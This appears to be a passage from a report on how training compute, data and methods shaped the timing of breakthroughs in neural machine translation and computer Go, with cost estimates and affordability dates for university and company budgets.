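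### Translation networks in 1997

Two groups in Spain had the basic design of the 2014 networks seventeen years earlier. One of them, Forcada and Ñeco (1997), described a network in *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation* that built an internal state from the whole input string and then unfolded that state into the output string, a design now called an encoder–decoder. They showed that it could learn simple translation tasks.

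*Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, 1997) compared the two methods on English and Spanish sentences describing arrangements of circles, squares and triangles, with a vocabulary of about 30 words. On the hardest version of the task, a network with 80,360 connections, trained on 3,000 sentence pairs, got 98.4% of 6,000 test translations exactly right. The best competing method, a finite-state model that learned word-by-word translation rules from the same pairs, got 48.7%. On an easier version, the network did about as well with 500 pairs as the finite-state model did with 5,000. But the networks took days or weeks to train, compared with minutes for the finite-state models.

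One of the smaller networks had 17,160 connections and needed 1,000 to 3,000 passes through its data. Training it with 2,000 passes through 1,000 sentences of 15 words would take about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. A 1997 personal computer running at about 10^7 useful FLOP/s would have needed three or four days, which fits the times that Castaño and colleagues reported.

*On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* (2020) attributes the end of this work to shortages of parallel text and computing power. Computing power was indeed short, since the same personal computer would have needed about 7,000 years to train one of the 2014 networks. The shortage of text is less clear, because around 1990 IBM's researchers were already building statistical translators from the bilingual record of Canada's parliament, which ran to tens of millions of words.

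For the next fifteen years, neural networks were used in translation mostly to support statistical systems, for example by scoring phrases or re-ranking candidate translations. In 2013, Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom revived the idea of translating with a single network.

### Ten days on eight graphics cards

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, had moved to Google by 2014. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used two recurrent networks, which take in a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. The first turned an English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second produced a French sentence from those numbers, one word at a time. Both used the LSTM, a 1997 design with gates that help a network keep information over many steps.

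"Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks" (2014) describes a translation network trained on 12 million sentence pairs, with 304 million English words and 348 million French ones, from a collection for WMT, an annual translation contest. A single graphics card processed 1,700 words a second, so the 7.5 passes through the data would have taken 33 days. The researchers judged this too slow and split the network across a machine with eight cards. Four cards each ran one of the network's four layers, and the other four shared the work of scoring 80,000 French words as candidates for the next word. The eight cards together processed 6,300 words a second, and training took about ten days.

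| System, English to French, WMT 2014 test | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Best contest entry (phrase-based) | 37.0 |
| Phrase-based baseline, with five networks re-ranking its candidates | 36.5 |
| Five networks combined | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based baseline | 33.3 |
| One network | 30.6 |
| One network, English words in their normal order | 26.2 |

A single network scored below the phrase-based baseline. Only the combination of five beat it, and that was still more than two points behind the best contest entry. The last two rows show the effect of feeding in each English sentence backwards. This puts the first English words close to the first French words, which makes the link between them easier to learn. It raised the score by about four points and required no extra compute.

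### One card and a better idea

An encoder–decoder has to squeeze a sentence of any length into a fixed set of numbers, and early versions did badly on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the decoder look back at the input instead. The encoder keeps a vector h[j] for every input word. Before it produces output word i, the decoder gives each input word a weight between 0 and 1 and takes the weighted average:

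**c[i] = α[i,1]h[1] + α[i,2]h[2] + … + α[i,n]h[n]**

The weights α add up to 1, and a small network learns to set them along with everything else. Researchers call this mechanism attention.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained each network on a single GPU and reported the training hours, which makes their results unusually useful for separating the effect of compute from the effect of ideas. The networks below all used the same GPU model, Nvidia's Quadro K6000, and the same 348 million words of text.

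| System | Hours on one card | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Network without attention | 108 | 17.8 |
| Network with attention | 111 | 26.8 |
| Network with attention, trained longer | 252 | 28.5 |
| Phrase-based baseline | not comparable | 33.3 |

At almost equal compute, attention added nine BLEU points, while another 141 hours of training added less than two. Over all sentences, the best network still scored well below the phrase-based system, largely because its vocabulary had only 30,000 words in each language. On sentences made up entirely of words in its vocabulary, it scored 36.2 against the phrase-based system's 35.6, although the phrase-based system was also trained on 418 million words of extra text.

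A month later, Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014) dealt with the missing words in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained their networks to mark each unknown French word with the position of the matching English word, then used a dictionary to translate that word. Eight networks combined, trained on 36 million sentence pairs, scored 37.5, half a point above the best contest entry and the first win for a neural system on this test. Both the positions and the dictionary came from a word-alignment program of the kind that phrase-based systems use. Without them, the same eight networks scored 35.6.

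### What the 2014 run cost

Most of the 384 million parameters in Sutskever's network are tables that the network looks words up in, which takes almost no arithmetic. An English word passes through 32 million parameters in the encoder. A French word passes through 32 million in the decoder and another 80 million that score the vocabulary. With two FLOP per multiply-and-add step, the usual factor of three for training, and 7.5 passes:

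**(304 million × 32 million + 348 million × 112 million) × 2 × 3 × 7.5 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP**

This is between four and five times AlexNet's training compute. Spread over ten days, it is 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

Sutskever and colleagues didn't name their cards. One candidate is Nvidia's Titan Black, which the Bahdanau group also used. It cost about $1,000 and had a peak speed of about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Eight of them would have run at 6.4% of their peak, and the cost formula gives:

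**2.2 × 10^18 / (5 × 10^9 × 0.064 × 864,000) ≈ $8,000**

The utilization here was calculated by assuming eight cards, so the formula could only return the price of eight cards. Utilization was low partly because the network split badly across cards. One card alone would have run at about 15%, and eight were only 3.7 times as fast as one. At the 40% utilization that Epoch AI suggests for networks of this kind, the hardware would have cost about $1,300. Data-centre cards of similar speed cost about $5,000 each, so if Google used eight of those, it spent closer to $40,000.

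The run that beat the contest's best entry was bigger. Luong and colleagues trained eight networks and reported that each took 10 to 14 days on an eight-card machine. Training them all at once would have required 64 cards, or $64,000 at the gaming price. One machine could have trained them one after another in three to four months. That may be an underestimate, because at the speed they quoted, eight passes through all 36 million pairs would have taken about a month per network. The 10 to 14 days probably refer to a 12-million-pair subset that they also used.

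### From a test set to Google Translate

Winning the WMT contest is stronger evidence than a higher score on the previous year's test. *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation* reports that WMT received one neural entry in 2015 and that phrase-based systems outperformed it. That can't be the full picture for every language pair, because *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reports a new record of 25.9 on that year's English–German test, one point above a system that was already partly neural. In 2016 the University of Edinburgh's neural system produced state-of-the-art results at the contest, and by 2017 most entries were neural and most of those beat the phrase-based ones. Judged by the contest, neural systems therefore overtook phrase-based ones about two years later than they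 did judged by test scores.

Google replaced its phrase-based system in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. It broke rare words into common fragments, so it no longer needed a dictionary. Twelve copies of the network trained at once and shared their updates, each running on eight Nvidia K80 graphics processors. Training on the 36 million English–French pairs took about six days on these 96 processors. One network scored 38.95 BLEU on the 2014 test, and a combination of eight reached 41.16 after a further training stage of about three days per network. That stage raised the BLEU score, but people comparing the translations saw no improvement.

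Human raters also compared the systems on 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each language pair. On a scale from 0 to 6, the phrase-based system averaged 4.93 for English to French, the neural system 5.30 and human translators 5.50. Google's headline claim of 60% fewer translation errors means that the neural system closed 60% of the gap in scores between the phrase-based system and human translators. That share ranged from 58% to 87% across the six language pairs. The sentences were short and isolated, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system translated whole documents.

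Nvidia sold K80 processors in pairs, on boards that cost about $5,000 at launch. If Google's count of 96 refers to single processors, they cost about $240,000, or about half a million dollars with servers and a network. Gaming cards of 2016 with the same total peak speed would have cost about $28,000, though they would have been hard to use in a data centre. All of these prices are far below $10 million but above what a university group could usually spend on one project.

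The training price leaves out the cost of running the finished system for millions of people, which Wu and colleagues treated as a serious obstacle. A company had to solve this problem before it could replace its product, though a laboratory could win the contest without doing so. Translating 6,003 test sentences took 3,028 seconds on a machine with a K80 GPU and 1,322 seconds using only the machine's CPUs. Google's own chip, the TPU, cut the time to 384 seconds, and Google used TPUs to serve translations to the public.

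### How much text does a network need?

In 2017 many researchers believed that neural translation worked only with very large parallel corpora. The standard evidence was *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), by Philipp Koehn, who had helped to invent phrase-based translation, and Rebecca Knowles. They took 385.7 million English words with their Spanish translations, halved the collection repeatedly until it was 1/1024 of its original size, and trained a neural and a phrase-based system at each size.

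| English words in the training text | Neural BLEU | Phrase-based BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million (1/1024) | 1.6 | 16.4 |
| 24.1 million (1/16) | 25.7 | 24.7 |
| 385.7 million (all) | 31.1 | 28.4 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words of training text. Between the smallest slice and the 1/16 slice, each doubling of the text added about four points to the neural score and 1.4 to the phrase-based one. On the full set, the neural system also beat a phrase-based system that scored 30.4 with a language model built from two billion extra words of Spanish.

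The smallest neural system produced fluent Spanish that had nothing to do with the English. It turned a sentence about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into a phrase about a coordinating body for an announcement of self-determination. Output became respectable at 1/64 of the data, or about six million words.

Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, pointed out that the small networks in this comparison had used settings meant for large datasets. They repeated the comparison on German-to-English translation of TED talk transcripts, using between 100,000 and 3.2 million English words. They started from settings close to those of Koehn and Knowles and added improvements one after another.

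| System | BLEU, 100,000 words | BLEU, 3.2 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 15.9 | 26.6 |
| Neural, 2017 settings | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| + general improvements, such as dropout and a deeper network | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| + vocabulary cut from 14,000 word fragments to 2,000 | 12.1 | not run |
| + smaller batches of examples | 12.4 | 32.0 |
| + heavier dropout, including whole words | 15.9 | 33.6 |
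| + further tuning for small data | 16.6 | 32.8 |

The tuned network beat the phrase-based system at every training-set size. On Korean to English, with 2.3 million English words, the same recipe scored 10.4 against the phrase-based system's 6.6. Smaller vocabularies helped because a network can't learn much about a word fragment that appears only a few times in the training data. Dropout helped by reducing overfitting, as it had in AlexNet.

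The two experiments used different languages and different kinds of text, so dividing 15 million by 100,000 only roughly measures how far the threshold fell. Sennrich and Zhang also put the 2017 crossing point at more than 100 million words, which probably refers to the phrase-based system with the extra Spanish. Their own data give a cleaner comparison. The network still lost at 3.2 million words with the 2017 settings but won at 100,000 with theirs, so better tuning cut the data it needed at least 32-fold.

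A method's data threshold therefore changes over time, just as its compute threshold does. Anyone who used the 2017 curve to list the languages in which neural translation could win would have left out many where it could win within two years, with no new text. But a system can win without being useful. At a BLEU score of 16, neither system helps a reader much, and both need far more text to improve.

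The large data requirements that researchers saw in 2017 came partly from the training methods of the time. The 1997 results also suggest this, since the network needed a tenth as many examples as the competing method on those toy sentences.

### Which input arrived last?

The training text existed years before neural translation won. Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, dates from 2005, and its French side had 61 million words by the 2014 contest, four times the 2017 threshold. The winning run of 2014 used far more text, mostly from United Nations documents and crawls of bilingual websites. The largest of the crawled collections had been part of the contest since around 2009. By 2016, Google's private corpora were 100 to 1,000 times the size of the contest's.

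Universities got enough compute later. In 2007, training a network like Sutskever's on one of the first cards that could run CUDA would have taken about sixteen months at 15% of the card's peak speed. The network also would not have fit in the card's memory, because its parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes, twice what the card had.

There is an equally good case that the networks had lacked the right methods. Attention, input reversal and rare-word handling were all new in 2014, and each added between two and nine points, while the networks' winning margin was half a point. None needed much more hardware than the version it replaced. The 1997 encoder–decoder had the right basic design, but it wouldn't have beaten a phrase-based system with any amount of training text.

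These explanations overlap, because finding such methods takes many trials. Wu and colleagues wrote that the long training times of neural systems slowed experiments and innovation. With one machine, a group can try perhaps thirty ideas a year if each result takes ten days, but it can't finish testing even one in a year if each result takes sixteen months.

Google is the best test of the claim because it had money, text and a strong commercial interest in translation from 2005 on. It still took nine years to produce a winning network, and the price of hardware can't explain that delay.

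### The dates

The date when a laboratory could afford the hardware depends on which training run counts. The eight cards for one network first fit within $10,000 in about 2013, or a little earlier with the cheapest gaming cards and a little later if the rest of the computer is included. Eight networks beat the contest's best entry, and the hardware to train them all at once in two weeks would not have fit that budget until about 2020. A laboratory with one machine could have trained them one after another in 2014, in three or four months.

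On the company budget, training would have become affordable in roughly 2002, using desktop computers. One network would have needed about 1,500 of them, costing $1.5 million, and eight networks would have cost $12 million. These dates are optimistic for the same reason as AlexNet's, but by 2007 graphics cards for the same job would have cost well under $1 million.

| | Machine translation |
|---|---|
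| Affordability date, $10,000 | about 2013 for one network, about 2020 for the winning eight |
| Affordability date, $10 million | 2000 to 2002 |
| Data date | 2005 to 2009 |
| Crossover | 2014 on the test set, 2016 in the contest |
| Lag, laboratory budget | about 1 year, or a win 6 years early |
| Lag, company budget | 5 to 9 years |

These lags use the date of the 2014 result, and using the contest date instead would add two years to each. The laboratory lag is short partly because these researchers, like AlexNet's, chose network sizes that fit their GPUs. The company lag is the longest so far that doesn't require guessing when a dataset could have been collected, since the text and the statistical systems trained on it were already in use.

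## 2014 to 2026: Go, and the move from university to company budgets

In 2014 a university group could still compete in machine translation with one graphics card per network. A learned program first beat the best engineered Go programs in 2015, and the company that built it used 50 cards for about a month.

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of it than the other. Programmers found it harder than chess, partly because a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, against about 35 in chess. Nobody had found a good rule for judging who was winning, either. Counting the pieces gives a fair idea in chess, but counting stones doesn't work in Go.

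From 2006, programs avoided the second problem by using Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a move, the program finishes the game from there many times with quick, partly random moves and counts the wins. It then spends more time on the moves that did well. The strongest programs guided this search with patterns, and fitted the weight of each pattern to expert games. People had designed the search and the features, so this report counts these programs as engineered, like the image recognisers that AlexNet beat. By 2014 they played as well as strong amateurs. Several came from universities, including the University of Alberta's Fuego, which won the small-board event at the 2009 Computer Olympiad.

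### Guessing an expert's next move

A recorded game between good players is already a labelled dataset, because every position comes with the move the player chose. Online Go servers had been saving such games for years, so nobody had to pay for labels as Li did for ImageNet.

In 2008, four years before AlexNet, Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained a small convolutional network on expert Go games. It predicted the expert's move 34.6% of the time, about as well as the best methods of the day, but it couldn't play at a reasonable level. In December 2014, two groups reported much larger networks.

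Clark and Storkey (2014, *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*) trained an eight-layer network at the University of Edinburgh on a single GTX 780, a gaming card that cost about $650. Ten passes through 14.7 million positions took four days. Based on the layer sizes, training used about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a third of AlexNet's training compute.

Time was their main constraint. A Go position has eight equivalent versions, counting rotations and reflections, and training on all of them would have taken almost a month. They instead forced the network's filters to be symmetrical, which served a similar purpose and took almost no extra time. They also wrote that bigger networks nearly always did better, and that they had kept theirs small to save time.

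They trained the network on two collections of games, and it correctly predicted 41.1% of the moves in one and 44.4% in the other. Playing its top prediction each turn, without looking ahead, it beat GNU Go, an older engineered program, in 85% to 91% of games, but Fuego in only 12% to 14%.

The other group had far more hardware. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), by Maddison, Huang and colleagues, came mostly from Google and its London subsidiary DeepMind. The group trained a 12-layer network on 27.4 million positions, using 50 graphics cards. It correctly predicted 55% of expert moves, while one member of the group, a strong amateur, predicted 52%. Their smallest network, with three layers, won 3.4% of its games against the program GNU Go, and the largest won 97%.

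When Pachi, a program like Fuego, simulated 100,000 games per move, it beat even the largest network in 89% of games. Maddison and colleagues then added a tree search of the same size to their network. This version beat the plain network in 87% of games, so it was probably about as strong as Pachi. The best commercial programs were much stronger, so learned methods had not yet won.

### What AlphaGo cost

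DeepMind's next program was AlphaGo. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network that guide its search. A policy network suggests moves, so the search can ignore most of the roughly 250 legal moves in a typical position. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search doesn't have to rely only on random playouts.

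| Training stage | Data | Time on 50 graphics cards | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network copies human moves | 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games | about 3 weeks | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Policy network improves by playing itself | 1.3 million games | 1 day | 2 × 10^18 FLOP |
| Value network learns to predict the winner | 30 million positions from self-play | 1 week | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP |

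The last column comes from the sizes of the networks. The policy network does about 1.4 billion multiply-and-add steps per position, and it saw 340 million batches of 16 positions, so the first stage took:

**1.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 340 × 10^6 × 16 ≈ 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP**

The 160,000 human games were enough to train the policy network but not the value network. Each game has only one result, and consecutive positions differ by a single stone, so the value network memorised who had won. Its error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The group then had the policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. Training the value network on these positions made the two errors nearly equal. Extra compute made up for the shortage of data, as it had on a smaller scale when AlexNet was trained on shifted crops of the same photographs.

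Silver and colleagues don't report how long it took to play those 30 million games. At about 200 moves each, playing them would take another 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or eight days on the same cards. That brings the whole run to about 8 × 10^19 FLOP over 37 days, 160 times AlexNet's training compute.

Almost all of that increase came from using 25 times as many cards for nearly seven times as long. Each of AlphaGo's 50 cards sustained about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, the same as each of AlexNet's two cards three years earlier, probably because the newer cards ran at a smaller share of their peak speed.

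AlphaGo also needed a lot of hardware to play. One version ran on a single machine with 48 processors and eight graphics cards. A larger version, spread over many machines, used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics cards, more than three times as many cards as the training run used. In October 2015 the larger version beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-size Go without a head start, and experts had thought that was at least a decade away.

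The crossover is between programs, so it doesn't depend on that match. The single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against the other programs of the day. Silver and colleagues also rated versions of AlphaGo with parts removed, on a scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games.

| Program | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo on one machine | 2,890 |
| Policy network and random playouts, no value network | 2,416 |
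| Policy and value networks, no random playouts | 2,177 |
| Crazy Stone, the strongest engineered program | 1,929 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Pachi | 1,298 |

With only its policy network and ordinary random playouts, AlphaGo was rated nearly 500 Elo points above Crazy Stone, which corresponds to winning about 94% of games. That version needs only the first training stage. A policy network with two-thirds as many filters per layer did just as well inside AlphaGo, because its speed made up for its lower accuracy. Training it would have taken about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, a quarter of AlphaGo's full training compute.

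### Graphics cards and TPUs

AlphaGo trained on graphics cards and also ran on them in this first win, against Fan Hui. It used TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in its March 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

| Version | Result | Chips used to play | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 | 176 graphics cards | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
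| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 against top professionals online, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day version) | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The ratings come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The first TPUs could run a finished network quickly but couldn't train one, so in the Lee Sedol match they helped AlphaGo only by evaluating positions faster. The networks were also larger than in the Fan version, had trained for longer (several months), and had learned to predict the winner from games that AlphaGo itself had played. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the gain from Fan to Lee came from the chips.

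*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) charts the rated power of the playing hardware, which fell from over 40,000 watts for the Fan version to roughly 10,000 for the Lee version, and then to a small fraction of that. It attributes the drop first to better hardware and later to better algorithms. Master used a twelfth as many TPUs as the Lee version and was more than 1,100 Elo points stronger.

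### Self-play without human games

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. It started with random weights and played against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move. Because the search looked ahead, it usually picked better moves than the network alone. The network then trained to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner, and the improved network made the next searches stronger.

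The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. The program overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, and the finished version beat it by 100 games to none. Silver and colleagues report that 64 graphics processors adjusted the network's weights, but not how many machines played the games.

An outside estimate in *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* fills the gap. A move took 0.4 seconds on a machine with four TPUs, and a game lasts about 211 moves, so playing 4.9 million games in three days takes:

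**4.9 × 10^6 × 211 × 0.4 s / 259,200 s ≈ 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs**

At Google's rental price of $6.50 an hour in March 2018, that comes to about $3.0 million. This is probably too high, because $6.50 was the price for a board with four second-generation chips, and the estimate applies it to each first-generation chip. The 40-day run played six times as many games with a network twice as deep, and would have cost about $35 million on the same assumptions.

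Self-play used nearly all of the compute. Each of the 1,600 simulations needs one pass through the network, at about 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, so the three-day run used about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP on self-play. Fitting the network to those games took about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 400 times less. TD-Gammon used much less compute to produce its games because it looked only one move ahead.

AlphaZero, the next version, dropped the remaining features specific to Go. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games against itself and 64 second-generation TPUs to train its network on them (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours of training, and the same method overtook the best chess program after four.

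### KataGo

Facebook repeated DeepMind's result with ELF OpenGo, which trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 data-centre cards for about two weeks. Volunteers repeated it more slowly with Leela Zero, lending their own computers for several years. Then David Wu, an engineer at the trading firm Jane Street, asked how much of this compute was necessary.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, which also starts from random play and uses no human games. KataGo trained for 19 days on about 27 V100 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, compared with 74 for ELF. It beat ELF in 239 of 400 games when both programs did the same amount of search, and won slightly more when both had the same amount of time. Wu also removed each of his changes in two-day test runs to see how much longer training would take without it.

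| Change | Training time without it |
|---|---|
| Predict who will own each point of the board, and the score | 1.65× |
| Give every part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60× |
| Supply a few Go-specific measurements, such as whether a group can escape capture | 1.55× |
| Search quickly on most turns, so that more games finish | 1.37× |
| Predict the opponent's reply as well | 1.30× |
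| Try more unlikely moves, then leave the bad ones out of the training examples | 1.25× |

Multiplied together, these come to about nine. The rest of the fifty-fold saving probably came from other engineering differences and effects that grow in longer runs. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it as it improved, so the early games took less compute.

The most useful change was to train the network to predict who will own each point as well as who will win, because errors in the ownership predictions show which part of the board it misjudged. The winner alone provides one bit of information after some 200 moves, which makes it hard to learn which moves mattered. Turing noticed a version of this problem in 1950, when he worried that reward and punishment would teach a machine too slowly.

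Two of the changes reintroduced human knowledge of Go, and together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6. The other four, which could apply to other games, cut it by a factor of about 3.6. At the price trends for graphics cards, the price of compute would take 12 to 14 years to fall fifty-fold. Wu achieved a fifty-fold saving within about two years of AlphaGo Zero.

### Could a university group have won?

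| Run | Hardware | Time | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Storkey, 2014 | 1 gaming card | 4 days | $650 |
| AlphaGo Fan, 2015 | 50 graphics cards | about 37 days | $50,000 to $250,000 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 5,064 TPUs | several days | not for sale |
| ELF OpenGo, 2018–19 | 2,000 V100s | 13 to 14 days | $20 million |
| KataGo, 2019 | about 27 V100s | 19 days | $270,000 |

The prices are approximate and leave out servers and networking. AlphaGo's price is a range because DeepMind may have used gaming cards at about $1,000 each or data-centre cards at about $5,000 each. A V100 cost about $10,000. AlphaGo's run cost at least five times the laboratory budget but far less than the company budget, while ELF's cost twice the company budget. Renting the hardware for a two-week run would have been much cheaper than buying it.

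Repeating AlphaGo's training in 37 days would have required about $16,000 of gaming cards in 2017 and $6,000 in 2020, assuming newer cards ran at the same share of their peak speed as older ones. By this estimate, a laboratory could have afforded the training around 2019. DeepMind won about four years earlier because it could spend more.

The version without a value network could have come sooner. Ten $1,000 cards, each running as fast as DeepMind's did, could have trained the smaller policy network in about seven weeks. A laboratory with $10,000 might therefore have beaten Crazy Stone in 2015, if it had accepted a slower run and known exactly what to train. Clark and Storkey proposed adding such a network to a tree search, and wrote that the result could surpass the programs of the day. But their training runs took four days on one card, and they had tested their ideas on smaller networks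 that took a day each. A group whose runs take seven weeks can make only about seven attempts a year.

The choice of method moves the date far more than the choice of card does.

| Method | When $10,000 of chips could do it |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's three-day run | mid-2040s |
| KataGo's full 19-day run | late 2020 |
| AlphaGo's 2015 networks, in 37 days | about 2019 |
| The first two days of KataGo's run, spread over 37 days | 2010 |

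The first row assumes that the run achieves 40% of peak speed and that prices keep halving every two to two and a half years. At 2025 prices for gaming cards, the hardware would still cost about $5 million. The last row uses Wu's two-day test runs, which he describes as reaching roughly professional strength. Thirteen GTX 580s could have matched those runs in 2010 for about $6,500, though the cards would probably have been less efficient than this estimate assumes. So with the methods of 2019, a laboratory could have reached professional strength in Go about five years before DeepMind did. A forecaster in 2010 would have needed to know those methods to predict this.

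### The decision to spend

DeepMind beat Fan Hui at Go just as companies began to train the much larger models that Sevilla and colleagues identified. Training compute was already doubling about every six months.

The dollar cost of training grew almost as quickly as compute. Epoch AI combined estimates of training compute with chip prices for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022, and found that the cost of a final training run grew by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2 times. The estimate for any one system could be wrong by several times in either direction, but the trend fits the other figures. Price-performance improved by about a third a year, so spending growth of 3.2 times implies that compute grew about 4.2 times a year (3.2 × 1.33), close to the fourfold annual growth that comes from doubling every six months. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the growth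 in compute came from spending more money.

A budget that grows at this rate goes from $10,000 to $10 million in six years. Falling chip prices take about 25 years to produce the same thousandfold increase in compute. The expert forecast for Go, "at least a decade away", was wrong partly because networks and graphics cards improved, but also because DeepMind bought in one step the compute that a university would not have reached until 2019.

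Spending this much also changed who could do the research. After AlphaGo, a University of Alberta course page said the race to build a superhuman Go program was over and predicted that research on computer Go would continue mostly in companies. Even with a firm's hardware, Wu couldn't rerun AlphaZero or ELF to compare them directly with KataGo, because that would have taken thousands of chips.

### What a small group can do now

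Small groups have since caught up with the 2015 result. Wu reported that people had used his code to train Go programs from scratch to strong or top amateur level within days on a single graphics card. The typical academic in the 2024 survey had four GPUs. If these were RTX 4090s, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, they would cost about $6,400 and could repeat KataGo's whole 2019 run in about three weeks, assuming they ran at the same share of peak speed as the GPUs in that run.

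KataGo's later networks are stronger, but they trained for more than 15,000 V100-days, about 29 times as long as the 2019 run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). Training them on the same four gaming cards would take nearly two years, so a university can now afford to train the 2019 program but not the best one, even though the most efficient Go code is free.

Code and compute also don't guarantee a strong player. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the researcher Eric Jang explains how to build AlphaGo from scratch with modern AI tools. In *AutoGo*, the code for that project, he reports that his best model "plays OK" but misjudges which groups of stones can survive, because of the scoring rules it trained under. He treats the project mainly as a way to study automating AI research, which Go suits because its data is easy to generate and results come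 quickly.

The gap is much wider for language models. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million, which is 80 times the company budget and 80,000 times the laboratory budget. If prices halve every two to two and a half years, hardware equal to GPT-4's will not fit a laboratory budget until at least the 2050s. A laboratory that wants to reach that level sooner will need to repeat savings like Wu's several times.

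### The dates

These dates are for repeating AlphaGo Fan's training run in the roughly 37 days DeepMind took. The date for company budgets assumes the same desktop computers as the AlexNet estimate. In 2002, matching DeepMind's 50 GPUs would have taken about 15,000 of those computers, at a cost of $15 million, so the cost fell below $10 million in about 2003.

| | Go |
|---|---|
| Affordability date, $10,000 | about 2019 |
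| Affordability date, $10 million | about 2003 |
| Data date | 2008 to 2013 |
| Crossover | 2015 |
| Lag, laboratory budget | a win about 4 years early |
| Lag, company budget | 2 to 7 years |

Researchers were training on collections of professional games by 2008, and on the KGS server's records by 2013. A company that wanted expert games could probably have gathered them sooner, which would make the company lag as long as 12 years. For the first few of those years, the company would not have had Monte Carlo tree search, which was introduced in 2006. AlphaGo's policy network used the same kind of layers and units as AlexNet, and DeepMind combined it with tree search three years after AlexNet won.

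## 2016 to 2023: a count of dataset lags, and wins that came late

Image recognition got its dataset three years before its crossover, while translation researchers had enough text five to nine years before theirs. In 2016 the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in an Edge essay, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, that the shorter wait is typical. He listed six celebrated advances and calculated how old the main algorithm and dataset were at the time of each.

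| Advance | Algorithm and its age in years | Dataset and its age in years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts, 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 17 | 1.8 trillion words and symbols from web and news pages, 0 |
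| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 20 | 8.6 million documents, mostly reference works and books, 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network, 25 | ImageNet contest images, 4 |
| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 | A collection of more than 50 Atari games, 2 |
| Average | 18.2 | 2.7 |

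The averages are correct (109/6 and 16/6). Wissner-Gross concluded that good algorithms often sit in the literature until a large, high-quality dataset appears. He suggested that putting more effort into datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

### Testing the count

Much of the gap comes from the dates he chose. He dated each algorithm from its first publication, although most of the winning programs used later variants. He dated ImageNet and the Atari games from their release, but Watson's documents from their latest update, in 2010. Wikipedia, one of Watson's sources, opened in 2001, and counting from then raises the average dataset lag from 2.7 to 4.2 years. The choice of date also matters for algorithms. GoogLeNet used dropout, which Hinton's group described in 2012, so the newest method it depended on was at most two years old, while its dataset was four years old.

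Two of the cases hardly involve training data. Deep Blue won mainly through search and a scoring function that people had tuned, and the grandmaster games only helped it choose its opening moves. The Atari collection is software that lets a program play old video games, so the learner produced its own data, as TD-Gammon did. Removing Deep Blue strengthens Wissner-Gross's result, because the averages become 19 and 2 years. The averages change little when any single case is removed, but a lot when the dating rule changes.

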